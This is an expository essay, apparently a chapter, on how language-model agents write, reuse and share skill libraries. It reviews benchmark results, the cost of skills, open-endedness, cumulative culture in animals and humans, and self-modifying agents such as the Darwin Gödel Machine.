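Voyager wrote its own skills, while Odyssey's agent used a library that people had prepared. Agents built since late 2025 can do either, because Anthropic published an open format for skills that several other companies have adopted. Researchers have compared the two kinds of skill on office work, data analysis and programming. Skills written by people usually help. Self-written skills have given mixed results, which seem to depend heavily on what the agent could learn from when it wrote them.

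### What a skill contains

A skill in this format is a folder with a file called SKILL.md. The file begins with a name and a short description, then gives instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. At the start of a task, the harness shows the model only the names and descriptions. If one looks relevant, the model requests the full instructions and the harness copies them into the context window.

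The online shop's agent might have a skill like this:

```
name: check-thresholds
description: Use when a discount, fee or reward starts at the
  wrong quantity or amount.

1. Find the written rule and the line of code that applies it.
2. Run scripts/try_values.py, which tries the value just below
   the threshold, the threshold itself and the value just above.
3. Compare the three results with the rule. If there is no
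   written rule, ask the programmer.
```

*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) separates skills from tools and from records of past events. Web search is a tool. A skill for web research would add a procedure for using it, covering, for example, which sources to try first and what to do if a page fails to load. A note that a page failed to load last Tuesday is a record of a past event.

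Most skills are short. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skills in public collections, possibly including duplicates. In a sample of about 767,000, the median SKILL.md file had about 1,200 tokens, and 60 per cent of the folders contained only that file. The typical modern skill is therefore closer to a recipe than to one of Voyager's programs, and the model still has to carry out the steps.

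### From experience to a working skill

An agent first extracts a skill from its past work. After repairing the shop's discounts, free delivery and loyalty points, the agent could compare its records of the three jobs and write down the steps they shared. Failed attempts are also useful because they show which steps to avoid.

The next stage is testing. A good system would give the agent a fourth threshold problem, with and without the skill, and keep the skill only if it helped. Few systems are this strict. Some systems that Badhe and colleagues compare run automatic tests before storing a skill, others have a language model evaluate it, and at least one has no check at this stage.

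When a new task arrives, the model has to select skills based on their descriptions. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested this on 84 tasks. The agent always had the right skills available, but its success rate fell substantially when it had to decide for itself whether to load them, and fell again when irrelevant skills were mixed in.

Skills also need repair and removal. If the shop moves its pricing rules, someone has to correct the file path in the script, and if the shop abolishes discounts, part of the skill becomes useless. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) lists ten operations that systems perform on their libraries, including merging two skills, splitting one and deleting those that no longer help.

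### How much do skills from people help?

SkillsBench is the largest of the controlled comparisons described here. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, each with a set of curated skills that contributors wrote or took from public collections. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each task in each condition. The average success rate was 33.9 per cent without skills and 50.5 per cent with them, a gain G of 16.6 percentage points. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points.

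One task was to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents improvised statistical methods and succeeded in 1.9 per cent of attempts. With the curated skill, which named the distribution that American government hydrologists use for this purpose and gave the function calls to fit it, they succeeded in 68.5 per cent. The skill is potential intelligence in Gregory's sense, because hydrologists had worked out which distribution to use long before the agents attempted the task.

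The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and much smaller in software engineering, at 11.6. Li and colleagues suggest that models' training already covers programming more thoroughly, so a skill adds less there.

The average of 16.6 points is probably higher than users should expect in practice, because Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter for quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also did not test whether an equal amount of irrelevant text would have had some effect. They screened the task instructions for AI-written text but not the skills, so people may have drafted some of the skills with a model's help.

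Even these selected skills lowered success on 13 of the 87 tasks. In some cases the skill prescribed a complicated method where a simple one would have worked.

### Skills written without experience

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills. In the first session, the agent read the task, explored the files as needed and wrote skills for the task, but was told not to solve it. In the second, the same model started with an empty context and tried to solve the task using only those skills. The table gives success rates in per cent.

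| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

All three agents did worse with their own skills than with none. *SoK* describes an earlier version of the benchmark, in which the average loss across seven combinations was only 1.3 points. The two results are hard to compare because the models differed and the tasks have changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) documents how much the task set has varied between releases.

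Li and colleagues read through a few attempts to find out what went wrong. In one, the agent wrote a skill stating that a 3D scan was measured in millimetres and supplied a script to convert the units. The solver ran the script without checking it and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark later began to accept the millimetre reading too, so the error was partly in the test. In another attempt, the agent spent so long writing the skill that it never produced a solution.

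But faulty advice cannot explain the whole loss. In ten of twelve audited attempts with Codex and Gemini CLI, the solver never opened the skills. Unopened skills should barely change the score, yet these two agents lost more than 11 points. Missing attempts could account for one to three of those points if they were counted as failures, but the cause of the rest is unclear.

This experiment provides little evidence about learning from earlier tasks, because the agents had not done any. They could only write down what they already knew or could see in the files. The hydrologists' skill contained a decision that the agents were not making on their own, but a skill written from the model's weights may give nothing new to a solver with the same weights.

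### Skills written after practice

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a test of learning. It has 20 tasks, each in several versions with different data, for 100 versions in total. A model saw one version of a task and wrote skills for it. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted all the versions with those skills available. The study tried six models as the skill writer.

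The model wrote skills using four methods. In the one-shot method, it wrote them in a single pass. With self-feedback, it tried them on the task and revised them once. With teacher feedback, it could question a teacher that had access to the human-written skills but was not allowed to reveal them. The fourth method followed Anthropic's Skill Creator, a fixed series of steps for planning, writing and checking a skill.

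| Skills | Success (%) | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 727,000 |
| Human-written | 74.5 | 590,000 |
| One-shot | 30.4 | 461,000 |
| Self-feedback | 31.1 | 390,000 |
| Teacher feedback | 27.5 | 528,000 |
| Skill Creator | 27.3 | 406,000 |

Every method roughly tripled the success rate, but even self-feedback closed only about a third of the gap to the human-written skills. The differences among the four methods are small enough to be chance. The gap to the human-written skills is partly a result of task selection, because Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent failed at least half the time without skills and solved at least once with the human-written ones.

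Success was about the same on the version the writer had seen as on the others, so the skills carried over to new data. Their main weakness was that they left out important steps on every version. Nearly all were also plain instructions, while a third of the human-written skills included scripts.

Model-written skills made performance worse on some tasks. Sonnet 4.6 solved 40 per cent of the travel-planning problems without skills, 60 per cent with human-written skills, and between 3 and 17 per cent with model-written ones. Zhong and colleagues think that rigid procedures hinder work on open-ended tasks.

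More practice did not reliably produce better skills. Zhong and colleagues extended two of the methods to four rounds on three office tasks. Success rose briefly and then fell sharply with self-feedback, but kept rising with a teacher. In the one-shot method, success fell from 57 per cent to below 30 when the writer saw three or five versions of a task instead of one, apparently because it dropped useful details to cover every case. Three tasks are a small sample, but the difference between self-feedback and a teacher fits Dennett's point that an inner test needs accurate information from outside.

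### Learning through a series of tasks

*SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole life cycle of self-written skills. Its benchmark has 166 tasks in 20 families of eight or nine. The tasks in a family follow the same general workflow in different settings and get progressively harder. An agent starts each family with an empty skill library. After every task, it receives a description of what was missing or wrong and can then add, rewrite or delete skills before the next one.

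| Model | Without skills (%) | With own skills (%) | Change (points) | Tasks in which it used a skill (%) | Skills per family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7 | 71.1 | +8.4 | 45.8 | 1.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 28.3 | 34.9 | +6.6 | 32.5 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4 | 55.4 | +6.0 | 72.9 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.1 | 36.8 | +3.6 | 81.3 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.4 | 60.8 | +2.4 | 60.8 | 1.5 |
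| Kimi K2.5 | 55.4 | 56.0 | +0.6 | 66.9 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 2.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 37.4 | 36.8 | −0.6 | 51.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-Coder-Next | 45.2 | 44.6 | −0.6 | 12.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 24.7 | 24.1 | −0.6 | 66.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 52.4 | 46.4 | −6.0 | 84.9 | 1.1 |

The eleven models gained 1.8 points on average. One task is worth 0.6 points, so five of the models showed practically no effect. Opus 4.6 solved 14 more tasks with its skills, and GPT-5.3 Codex solved 10 fewer.

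When Zhao and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the full history of earlier tasks instead of skills, it solved only 51.0 per cent of tasks, fewer than with no history. Longer context therefore doesn't explain its gain from skills. Condensing the experience into a procedure evidently made it more useful, at least for this model.

According to Zhao and colleagues, nearly every model can write a skill, but models differ in whether they can repair a bad one. Once a wrong rule was in the library, models often repeated the mistake on later tasks. The Qwen models tended to write a new skill after almost every task and ended up with several that overlapped. A small library did not guarantee success either, since GPT-5.3 Codex kept about as few skills as Opus 4.6.

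The result for Opus 4.6 is some of the best evidence so far that an agent can pass the fourth test of a Gregorian user, which is whether it can examine and improve its own tools. The conditions were favourable, though, because the tasks came in related groups and a reliable checker identified the agent's mistakes. SkillFlow also has no human-written skills for comparison. These benchmarks cover models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models may be better at writing and repairing skills.

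### Do agents reuse what they store?

An agent with a skill library can improve without using it. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) found this in two mathematics systems whose better results had been attributed to learning reusable tools.

The first, LEGO-Prover, writes formal proofs and stores lemmas, small proven statements that can serve as steps in larger proofs. It learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 appeared in the prompts for the final, successful attempts, and just one appeared word for word in two solutions. Searching for lemma names instead of exact text found a few more reused lemmas, but none in more than two solutions.

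The second system, TroVE, writes Python functions. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran it on 3,201 questions, it kept 15 functions and reused two of them in a total of three correct solutions. One tested whether a number is a perfect square, and the other tested whether a number is prime.

They then prevented reuse and left the rest of each system much as it was. Without reuse, LEGO-Prover solved only one problem fewer on a small set of 12, and TroVE, given the same number of attempts per question, did better on three of the four subjects they tested. They concluded that the original gains came mostly from repeated attempts, error correction and majority voting. In terms of the generator and tester, the systems had gained extra proposals and better checks, but rarely used the library.

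Berlot-Attwell and colleagues pointed out that the problems might have been too varied for reuse, with their common parts already available in standard Python libraries. In a second paper on LEGO-Prover, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), they remained sceptical and asked researchers to give the systems they compare equal amounts of computation.

Agents in the newer experiments do reuse their skills. In SkillFlow, the library was empty for the first task of each family, so an agent could use a skill in at most 146 of the 166 tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex did so in 141, yet it had the worst result. A library can help only if the agent uses it, but use alone is far from enough. SkillFlow also guarantees that related tasks will follow, so it does not show that agents would find much to reuse in a more varied series of tasks.

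### Can one model use another's skills?

A skill is a text file, so an engineer can give it to any model. SkillLearnBench tests whether this works by having one agent, running Sonnet 4.6, use skills from all six writers. The next table averages the success rates over the four writing methods.

| Model that wrote the skills | Success of Sonnet 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.7 |
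| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.0 |

Sonnet did about as well with skills from Google's two larger models as with its own. Without skills, it succeeded 10.2 per cent of the time, and even skills written by the weakest model doubled that rate. But beyond a certain level, using a stronger model to write the skills made no difference. For a task about earthquakes, Opus 4.6 wrote a skill that hard-coded the name of the tectonic plate and the map projection, so it failed when another version of the task involved a different plate. Sonnet's skill was more flexible because it searched the data for the right column names.

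The benefit also depends on which model uses the skills. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested four models on SkillFlow's tasks with and without a package of evolved memory, which is broader than a set of skills. GPT-OSS-20B gained 10.2 points with the package, but the other three gained 2 points or less.

The benefit of curated skills also varies in SkillsBench, even for the same model in different harnesses. With identical skills, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Anthropic's harness and 11.1 in an open-source one. Skills can also make up for a weaker model, as Gregory's scissors example would suggest. MiniMax M2.7 succeeded in 18.1 per cent of attempts without skills and 34.9 per cent with them, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 without skills.

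### When does a skill pay for itself?

A skill can raise the success rate and still use more tokens than it saves. In an invented example, writing and testing a skill takes 40,000 tokens, and each use saves 6,000 because the agent doesn't have to work out the procedure again. The harness also has to list the skill in the context for every task, which adds 500 tokens whether or not the agent uses it.

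If the agent needs the skill in one task out of five, it saves 6,000 / 5 = 1,200 tokens per task on average. Subtracting the 500 for the listing leaves 700, so the skill makes up for the initial 40,000 tokens after about 57 tasks (40,000 / 700). If the agent needs it in only one task out of twenty, the average saving is 300 tokens, which is less than the 500 the listing uses. The skill then uses 200 more tokens per task than it saves, on average, and never makes up for the initial 40,000.

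In general, if W is the cost of writing, s the saving per use, p the share of tasks that use the skill and l the cost of listing it, the number of tasks needed to break even is

N = W / (ps − l),

provided that ps is greater than l. With these figures, the agent must use the skill in more than one task out of twelve.

The result depends heavily on the length of the description. A listing of 500 tokens is long, and if 50 were enough, even the skill used in one task in twenty would break even after 160 tasks. Testing delays the break-even point. If only one draft in four is good enough to keep, each useful skill takes 160,000 tokens to produce, and the skill used in one task in five needs about 229 tasks to break even.

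The calculation leaves out success, which often matters more than tokens. In SkillLearnBench, an attempt with self-feedback skills used barely half as many tokens as one without skills, but an agent can also use few tokens because bad instructions made it fail quickly. Dividing tokens by the success rate is fairer, and gives roughly 7.1 million tokens per solved problem without skills, 1.3 million with self-feedback skills and 0.8 million with human-written skills. These figures exclude the tokens used to write the skills.

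Savings from self-written skills vary by model. In SkillFlow, the cost per task fell by a third for Claude Opus 4.5 but rose by 46 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved no more tasks than before.

### Training a skill into the weights

In all the comparisons so far, the weights θ stayed fixed while the agent used its skills. Internalisation means learning to do a task without the tool one first used for it, and it requires changing θ. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a program adjusts θ to make the actions that led to success more likely.

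Badhe and colleagues classify SkillRL, a method from 2026, as learning from contrasts between successful and failed attempts and updating both the model and its skill library. Zhong and colleagues borrowed its cycle of attempts and revisions for their self-feedback method, but did not train the weights.

Training of this kind can improve performance in two ways. The model may get better at choosing and following skills, which helps only while the library is available, or it may learn the procedures themselves. Either could produce a high score for SkillRL in normal use, with the library attached, so such a score would not show that the model could do the tasks without the library.

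Comparing S₀, the success rate without the library, before and after training would show whether the model itself had improved, as with the pupils who practised on an abacus or a calculator. Even a large rise would need a control, since the model might have learned as much from the same amount of practice without a library.

A model trained with a code interpreter performed worse when it lost access to the interpreter, which suggests that models do not automatically learn to work without their tools. A model may absorb written instructions more easily than an interpreter's ability to calculate exactly, but training does little to make it absorb them if they are always available. One remedy is to supply the skills at first and gradually withdraw them. Badhe and colleagues list a method called Skill0, which aims to internalise skills and stores what it learns in the model itself.

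According to Li, even skills successfully stored in weights cannot be read or edited like text, and they work only with a compatible model. If the shop raised its discount threshold from ten items to twelve, a programmer could correct a written skill in a few seconds, while a model trained on the old rule might need more training. Badhe and colleagues similarly argue that company procedures often change faster than anyone can retrain a model.

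## Can an agent's stock of tools keep growing in value?

An agent in SkillFlow had eight or nine related tasks in which to improve its skills, too few to show whether the improvement would continue over hundreds or thousands of tasks, as it has in human culture over many generations. Research on open-endedness in machines and on cumulative culture in humans and other animals helps make the question precise.

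### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable to an observer. The observer tries to predict each product from the earlier ones, and ℓ(t, T) is the observer's expected error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products.

The products are novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with

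ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).

In other words, something harder to predict always lies ahead. The products are learnable if seeing more of them helps with the rest, so that

ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who follows the papers of another research lab. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading each paper helps the student predict the next. A television that shows random noise fails the definition, because the observer soon learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely, and after that no new pattern is more surprising than the earlier ones. A television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels also fails, because each channel surprises the observer but the old channels don't help predict the next one.

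A skill library can fail in the same way as the noisy television. If the shop's agent wrote a skill for every new discount, the library would grow as long as the shop kept introducing discounts, but anyone who had read ten of the skills could predict the eleventh.

The definition depends on the observer. Because no experiment runs forever, Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be open-ended up to a certain time. They argue that a language model trained on fixed data is not open-ended, because an observer who had learned that data would eventually learn nothing new from the model. But they leave open whether a model could keep recombining ideas in its context window if something outside the model checked the results. An agent with a library and a code interpreter is roughly such a system.

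### Useful as well as new

This definition doesn't require the products to be useful, but research on culture adds that condition. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) gives four criteria: an individual or group produces a new or modified behaviour, others learn it from them, the behaviour improves performance, and the cycle repeats so that the improvements build up.

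Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, which experimenters introduced, but no meerkat has improved on the habit, so the cycle does not repeat. Homing pigeons come closer to repeating it. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird of a pair with a newcomer. After five generations, the pairs flew shorter routes than birds that had made the same journey repeatedly without newcomers.

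The pigeons can't improve on the shortest route home. Human culture often avoids this kind of limit by combining separate inventions, finding new uses for old ones and creating new problems to solve. The motor car, for example, gave manufacturers a reason to develop better rubber tyres. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* attributes the diversity of human culture to exploiting more natural phenomena, rather than getting better at exploiting the same ones. Voyager could find better ways to get iron, but the code it wrote couldn't add a new metal to Minecraft.

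An agent with a skill library could in principle meet all four of Mesoudi and Thornton's criteria, if a model starting with an empty context counts as a new learner. Claude Opus 4.6 met them briefly in SkillFlow. But a library might meet them while storing only things the model could easily work out again.

### What could the model have worked out alone?

Researchers who study apes use the term "zone of latent solutions" for what an individual could work out alone, given suitable materials and a reason to try. Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020) argue in *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* that ape cultures consist largely or solely of such solutions. On this view, watching others may draw a young chimpanzee to the nuts and the stones, but it reinvents nut-cracking for itself.

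Similarity doesn't always result from copying, as two versions of the telephone game show. In the usual version, players whisper a sentence along a line and it soon changes beyond recognition. In the other, players pass along only a tap on the shoulder, and an independent helper whispers the sentence to each of them. Everyone ends up with nearly the same sentence, although no player copied it from another. Likewise, if ten agents have similar skills, the skill may have spread between them, or ten copies of the same model may each have written it.

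Testing individuals before they have anyone to learn from can show whether they would invent a skill on their own. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a machine that released food if they pulled out a drawer, put a wooden ball in it and pushed it back. About 75 balls lay nearby at all times, but no chimpanzee managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill after watching. This counts against the claim that apes cannot copy know-how, although a chimpanzee might have invented the skill in a longer trial.

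An agent's library extends what the model can achieve only if it holds something the bare model could not rewrite on demand. To test this, experimenters can give the model the tasks and the usual tools but no library, allow it plenty of attempts, and then add the library. If the model does as well without the library, the library only saves work. That seems to be true of most of Voyager's library, since Voyager succeeded almost as often without it. The curated skill for predicting floods did extend what agents could achieve in practice, but people had written it.

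The edge of the zone depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model that succeeds in only 2 per cent of independent attempts will succeed at least once in a hundred with a probability of

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

If the model has enough time and a good tester, it may still be able to use a skill that nobody could get it to show on demand.

*Complexity and technological evolution* warns that the evidence about humans is mostly indirect, such as stories of European explorers who failed to survive where local people lived well. People usually don't need to reinvent a technology from scratch, so the fact that they rarely do doesn't prove that one person couldn't. Agents are easier to study because an experimenter can delete an agent's tool library and start again, although the model's weights still contain what it learned from human culture in training.

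The most direct result comes from *GlossoGen* (2026), in which groups of language-model agents developed new languages. Only sufficiently strong models could do this, but weaker models could learn some of the languages they were unable to construct alone. Agents can therefore pass on something outside a weaker model's zone. It is harder to show that a library has gone beyond the zone of the strongest model that contributed to it, which continued growth would require.

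### Why combinations help and errors hurt

Suppose a library has 100 skills and an agent can use them in any order, with repeats. The number of sequences of three is

100³ = 1,000,000.

An agent with 100 skills can form 1,000,000 sequences of three skills, if skills can repeat, and adding one more skill creates another 30,301. Each new skill adds more sequences than the one before. Mesoudi and Thornton report that models of cultural evolution in which traditions can combine often produce exponential growth, and that the share of patents that combine earlier patents has risen since 1870.

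Most of the million sequences will be useless, though. If testing each one took a minute, testing them all would take nearly two years. A language model can skip most of them because it can partly predict which steps belong together. This makes it a much better generator than blind trial, but it still needs a tester for the sequences it proposes.

Long sequences also give errors more chances to occur. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, a ten-step sequence succeeds with a probability of

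0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

A twenty-step sequence would work 36 per cent of the time. For a ten-step sequence to work 90 per cent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99 per cent of the time.

An agent is much more reliable if it checks the result of each step. If it notices every failure and can try once more, each step succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.05², or 99.75 per cent, and the whole sequence succeeds about 98 per cent of the time. This assumes that the second try is independent of the first and that the failed step does no damage, such as deleting the wrong file, that would stop a second try from working.

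Copying errors also limit human culture. In a model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, learners imperfectly copy the most skilled person of the previous generation, and a population that is too small cannot sustain complex skills. Agents can copy files exactly, so stored programs don't decay in this way, but errors can still enter whenever an agent summarises or rewrites a skill. Other models suggest that progress may slow simply because each generation has more to learn. Similarly, an agent with more skills has to list more of them in its context and choose among them.

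### An agent that rewrites its own harness

A skill library adds procedures to an agent but doesn't change its harness. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues let an agent change the harness too. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead.

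They began with a simple programming agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system then repeated the following cycle until it had produced 80 new agents:

1. Software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. OpenAI's model o1 reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
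3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few offspring. Each agent's weight is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its offspring that can edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. With four offspring this falls to 0.1. An agent that solves a fifth of the tasks and has no offspring gets about 0.05, so the system still picks it occasionally. This matters because a poor agent can have good descendants. Two ancestors of the best agent in the SWE-bench run scored worse than their own parents.

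The language models' weights, the benchmark tasks, and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive all stayed fixed. The agents gave themselves tools for viewing selected lines and replacing a single piece of text. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best, which improves both the generator and the tester. Programmers had used similar methods before, so the underlying model could probably have written any of them if asked, but the search showed which changes helped.

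On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, was cheaper to run because OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the tasks. The score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on a small selection of them and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. The smaller rise on the full set suggests that the winner's score on the selection was too high, as tends to happen when one picks the best of many candidates on a few tasks. The SWE-bench figure may be too high for the same reason. Its first 60 tasks came from two open-source projects, and OpenAI has since found faulty tests in the benchmark.

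Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part changed:

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot, small selection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Keeping an archive made the most difference. Without one, a bad change harmed every later agent, and bad changes were common. Even in the full system, only 51 per cent of new agents could still edit code.

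The third row of results bears on Dennett's idea that thinking about one's thinking can continue without a visible limit. In that version the starting agent made every change, so the agent making the changes never improved. That version achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench. Letting the improved agents make the changes added another 11 points there and 10 on Polyglot. This is some of the clearest evidence for the fourth test of a Gregorian user, because the agents' revised tools apparently helped them make further revisions.

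The comparison is not conclusive. The full system cost about $22,000 for one two-week run on SWE-bench and the version with a fixed improver about $10,000, so some of the extra gain may come from extra computation. There is also a risk that o1's output revealed answers, since its instructions included the benchmark's hidden tests, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, against 14.2 for the starting agent, which suggests that at least some of its improvements were general.

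### Newer systems in 2026

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two systems that continue this work: the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of whole family lines to guide its search, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a task. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine beyond programming and also lets an agent edit the procedure that generates its future changes.

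*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls systems that can rewrite their own method of improvement "fully open-ended", in contrast to Voyager, which could not do this. The contrast is fair, but the label is too strong. Making more of a system editable removes one possible limit, yet the results could still level off.

The trading experiment by Lin and colleagues, which also covered five methods that evolve written skills, is a stronger test of whether stored improvements carry over. The best method, SkillBoost, beat the baseline by 1.597 on similar new tasks and by 0.537 under changed conditions. Switching its skills off lowered its score by 1.238, so most of the benefit depended on what it had stored. Trace2Skill also gained in both settings, by 0.822 and 0.293. The other three gained on similar tasks but fell below the baseline when conditions changed. However, each agent had only five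 learning episodes, so even SkillBoost's result is weak evidence about long-term growth.

### Do groups of agents build on each other's work?

Human culture accumulates across many people and generations, and several experiments have tried to reproduce this with language-model agents. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes one by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents repeatedly decided how much to give to one another. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived, and new agents received the survivors' advice before devising their own strategies. Cooperation and payoffs rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and cooperation fell with GPT-4o.

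Even the rise in cooperation with Claude may not show that agents learned from success. If Claude tends to make strategies slightly more generous when it rewrites them, cooperation would increase no matter which agents survived. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* therefore adds a neutral condition without selection to its own experiment. A gain that also appears there can't be due to choosing the better strategies.

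*TerraLingua* (2026) placed agents in a shared simulated world where they could create things for others to find and extend. In some conditions, the agents built on earlier creations and set up rules and institutions. In others, their societies collapsed or stopped developing, and neither greater intelligence nor larger scale was enough to prevent this. A long line of related creations meets Mesoudi and Thornton's criteria only if the later ones also work better.

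Mathematics offers a clearer measure of improvement. Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, had groups of small models (1 to 4 billion weights) solve problems, check one another's answers and store the ones that passed. The groups scored 8.8 to 18.9 points higher on average than the original models. Checking by other agents contributed most to the accumulation. But the models also trained on the stored solutions, which kept the gains going from one round to the next, so the result is not evidence that a shared library can sustain growth while the weights stay fixed.

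### Where growth slows

The underlying model may limit how much an agent's tools can grow in value. Zhang and colleagues say that the Darwin Gödel Machine is inherently limited by the models it uses, and their Polyglot results support this. After 80 rounds of changes, the best agent scored 30.7 per cent with o3-mini. The starting agent scored 32.0 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so replacing the model raised the score slightly more than the whole search did. Using the best agent's harness with Claude added only 1.3 points to Claude's score.

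On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0 per cent in the starting harness, no better than its predecessor, and 59.5 per cent in the harness that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The better model showed its advantage only with better tools. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may depend less on changes to the harness.

A weak tester can also stop growth, even when the model has good ideas. Lin and colleagues identify judging candidate updates as the main bottleneck for their trading agents, which agrees with Zhuang's finding that checking is important. Growth should therefore continue longer in mathematics and programming, where reliable checks are easier to get.

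Finally, an agent can run out of tasks to learn from. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent that learned to act in a simulated world with 25 billion variants of its tasks. New abilities started to level off after about a month of training, because neither the tasks nor the agent's neural network were rich enough. The number of variants evidently matters less than how much they differ, and the same applies to the million sequences in a library of 100 skills. AdA also learned by changing its weights, so an agent with fixed weights would probably reach such a limit sooner.

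The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed set of tasks, so it could not measure further progress once an agent had solved them all. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks develop along with the agents. Voyager's curriculum did this on a small scale, but its tasks all had to come from one game. An agent that works for people gets a wider range of tasks, because its users keep bringing it new problems, including some that its earlier work created.

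## Do tool-using agents stand on a rung of their own?

Dennett's tower sorts creatures, so an agent's place on it depends partly on what we count as the creature. In the online shop, that could be the language model, the model together with its harness and files, or the whole group of agents that share a library.

### Where does the agent end?

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* distinguishes the model, which it calls the predictive core, from the harness, the software that runs around it. The name comes from Descartes' division of mind and body, although the paper makes no claim about minds. The harness stores the memories, limits which tools are available and applies the rules for retrying and stopping, which are functions most people would assign to a mind.

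Philosophers have long argued about whether a mind can include things outside the head. Trott retells the best-known example, by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has a poor memory, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of Otto's mind because it does the job that Inga's memory does for her. Otto decides when to open his notebook, but in the discount repair, the harness copied the notes into the context before the model produced any text.

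If the model alone is the creature, it has plenty of tools but can't act or remember anything from one task to the next. If the creature also includes the harness and files, it can do both, but its memory is then part of it rather than a tool it uses. The boundary of this larger creature is hard to draw. An agent that can search the web does not contain the whole web, and Trott suggests counting only the components that contribute to the behaviour being explained, such as the pages the agent opened. In the discount repair, this rule includes the notes but also, awkwardly, pricing.py, the file the agent was supposed to fix.

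Where we draw the boundary of a creature also affects how many creatures we count. If a creature includes only the model, a thousand agents running on the same weights are one creature doing a thousand jobs. If it also includes an agent's files, they are a thousand creatures, which become less alike as they write more notes.

A group of agents with a shared library is the least convincing candidate. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, said that language in effect joins human brains into a single cognitive system, but he dismissed the idea of one gigantic mind. He meant that each brain benefits from the work of the others. By the same reasoning, the shared library is the agents' culture, and the Gregorian creature, if there is one, is the individual agent that draws on it.

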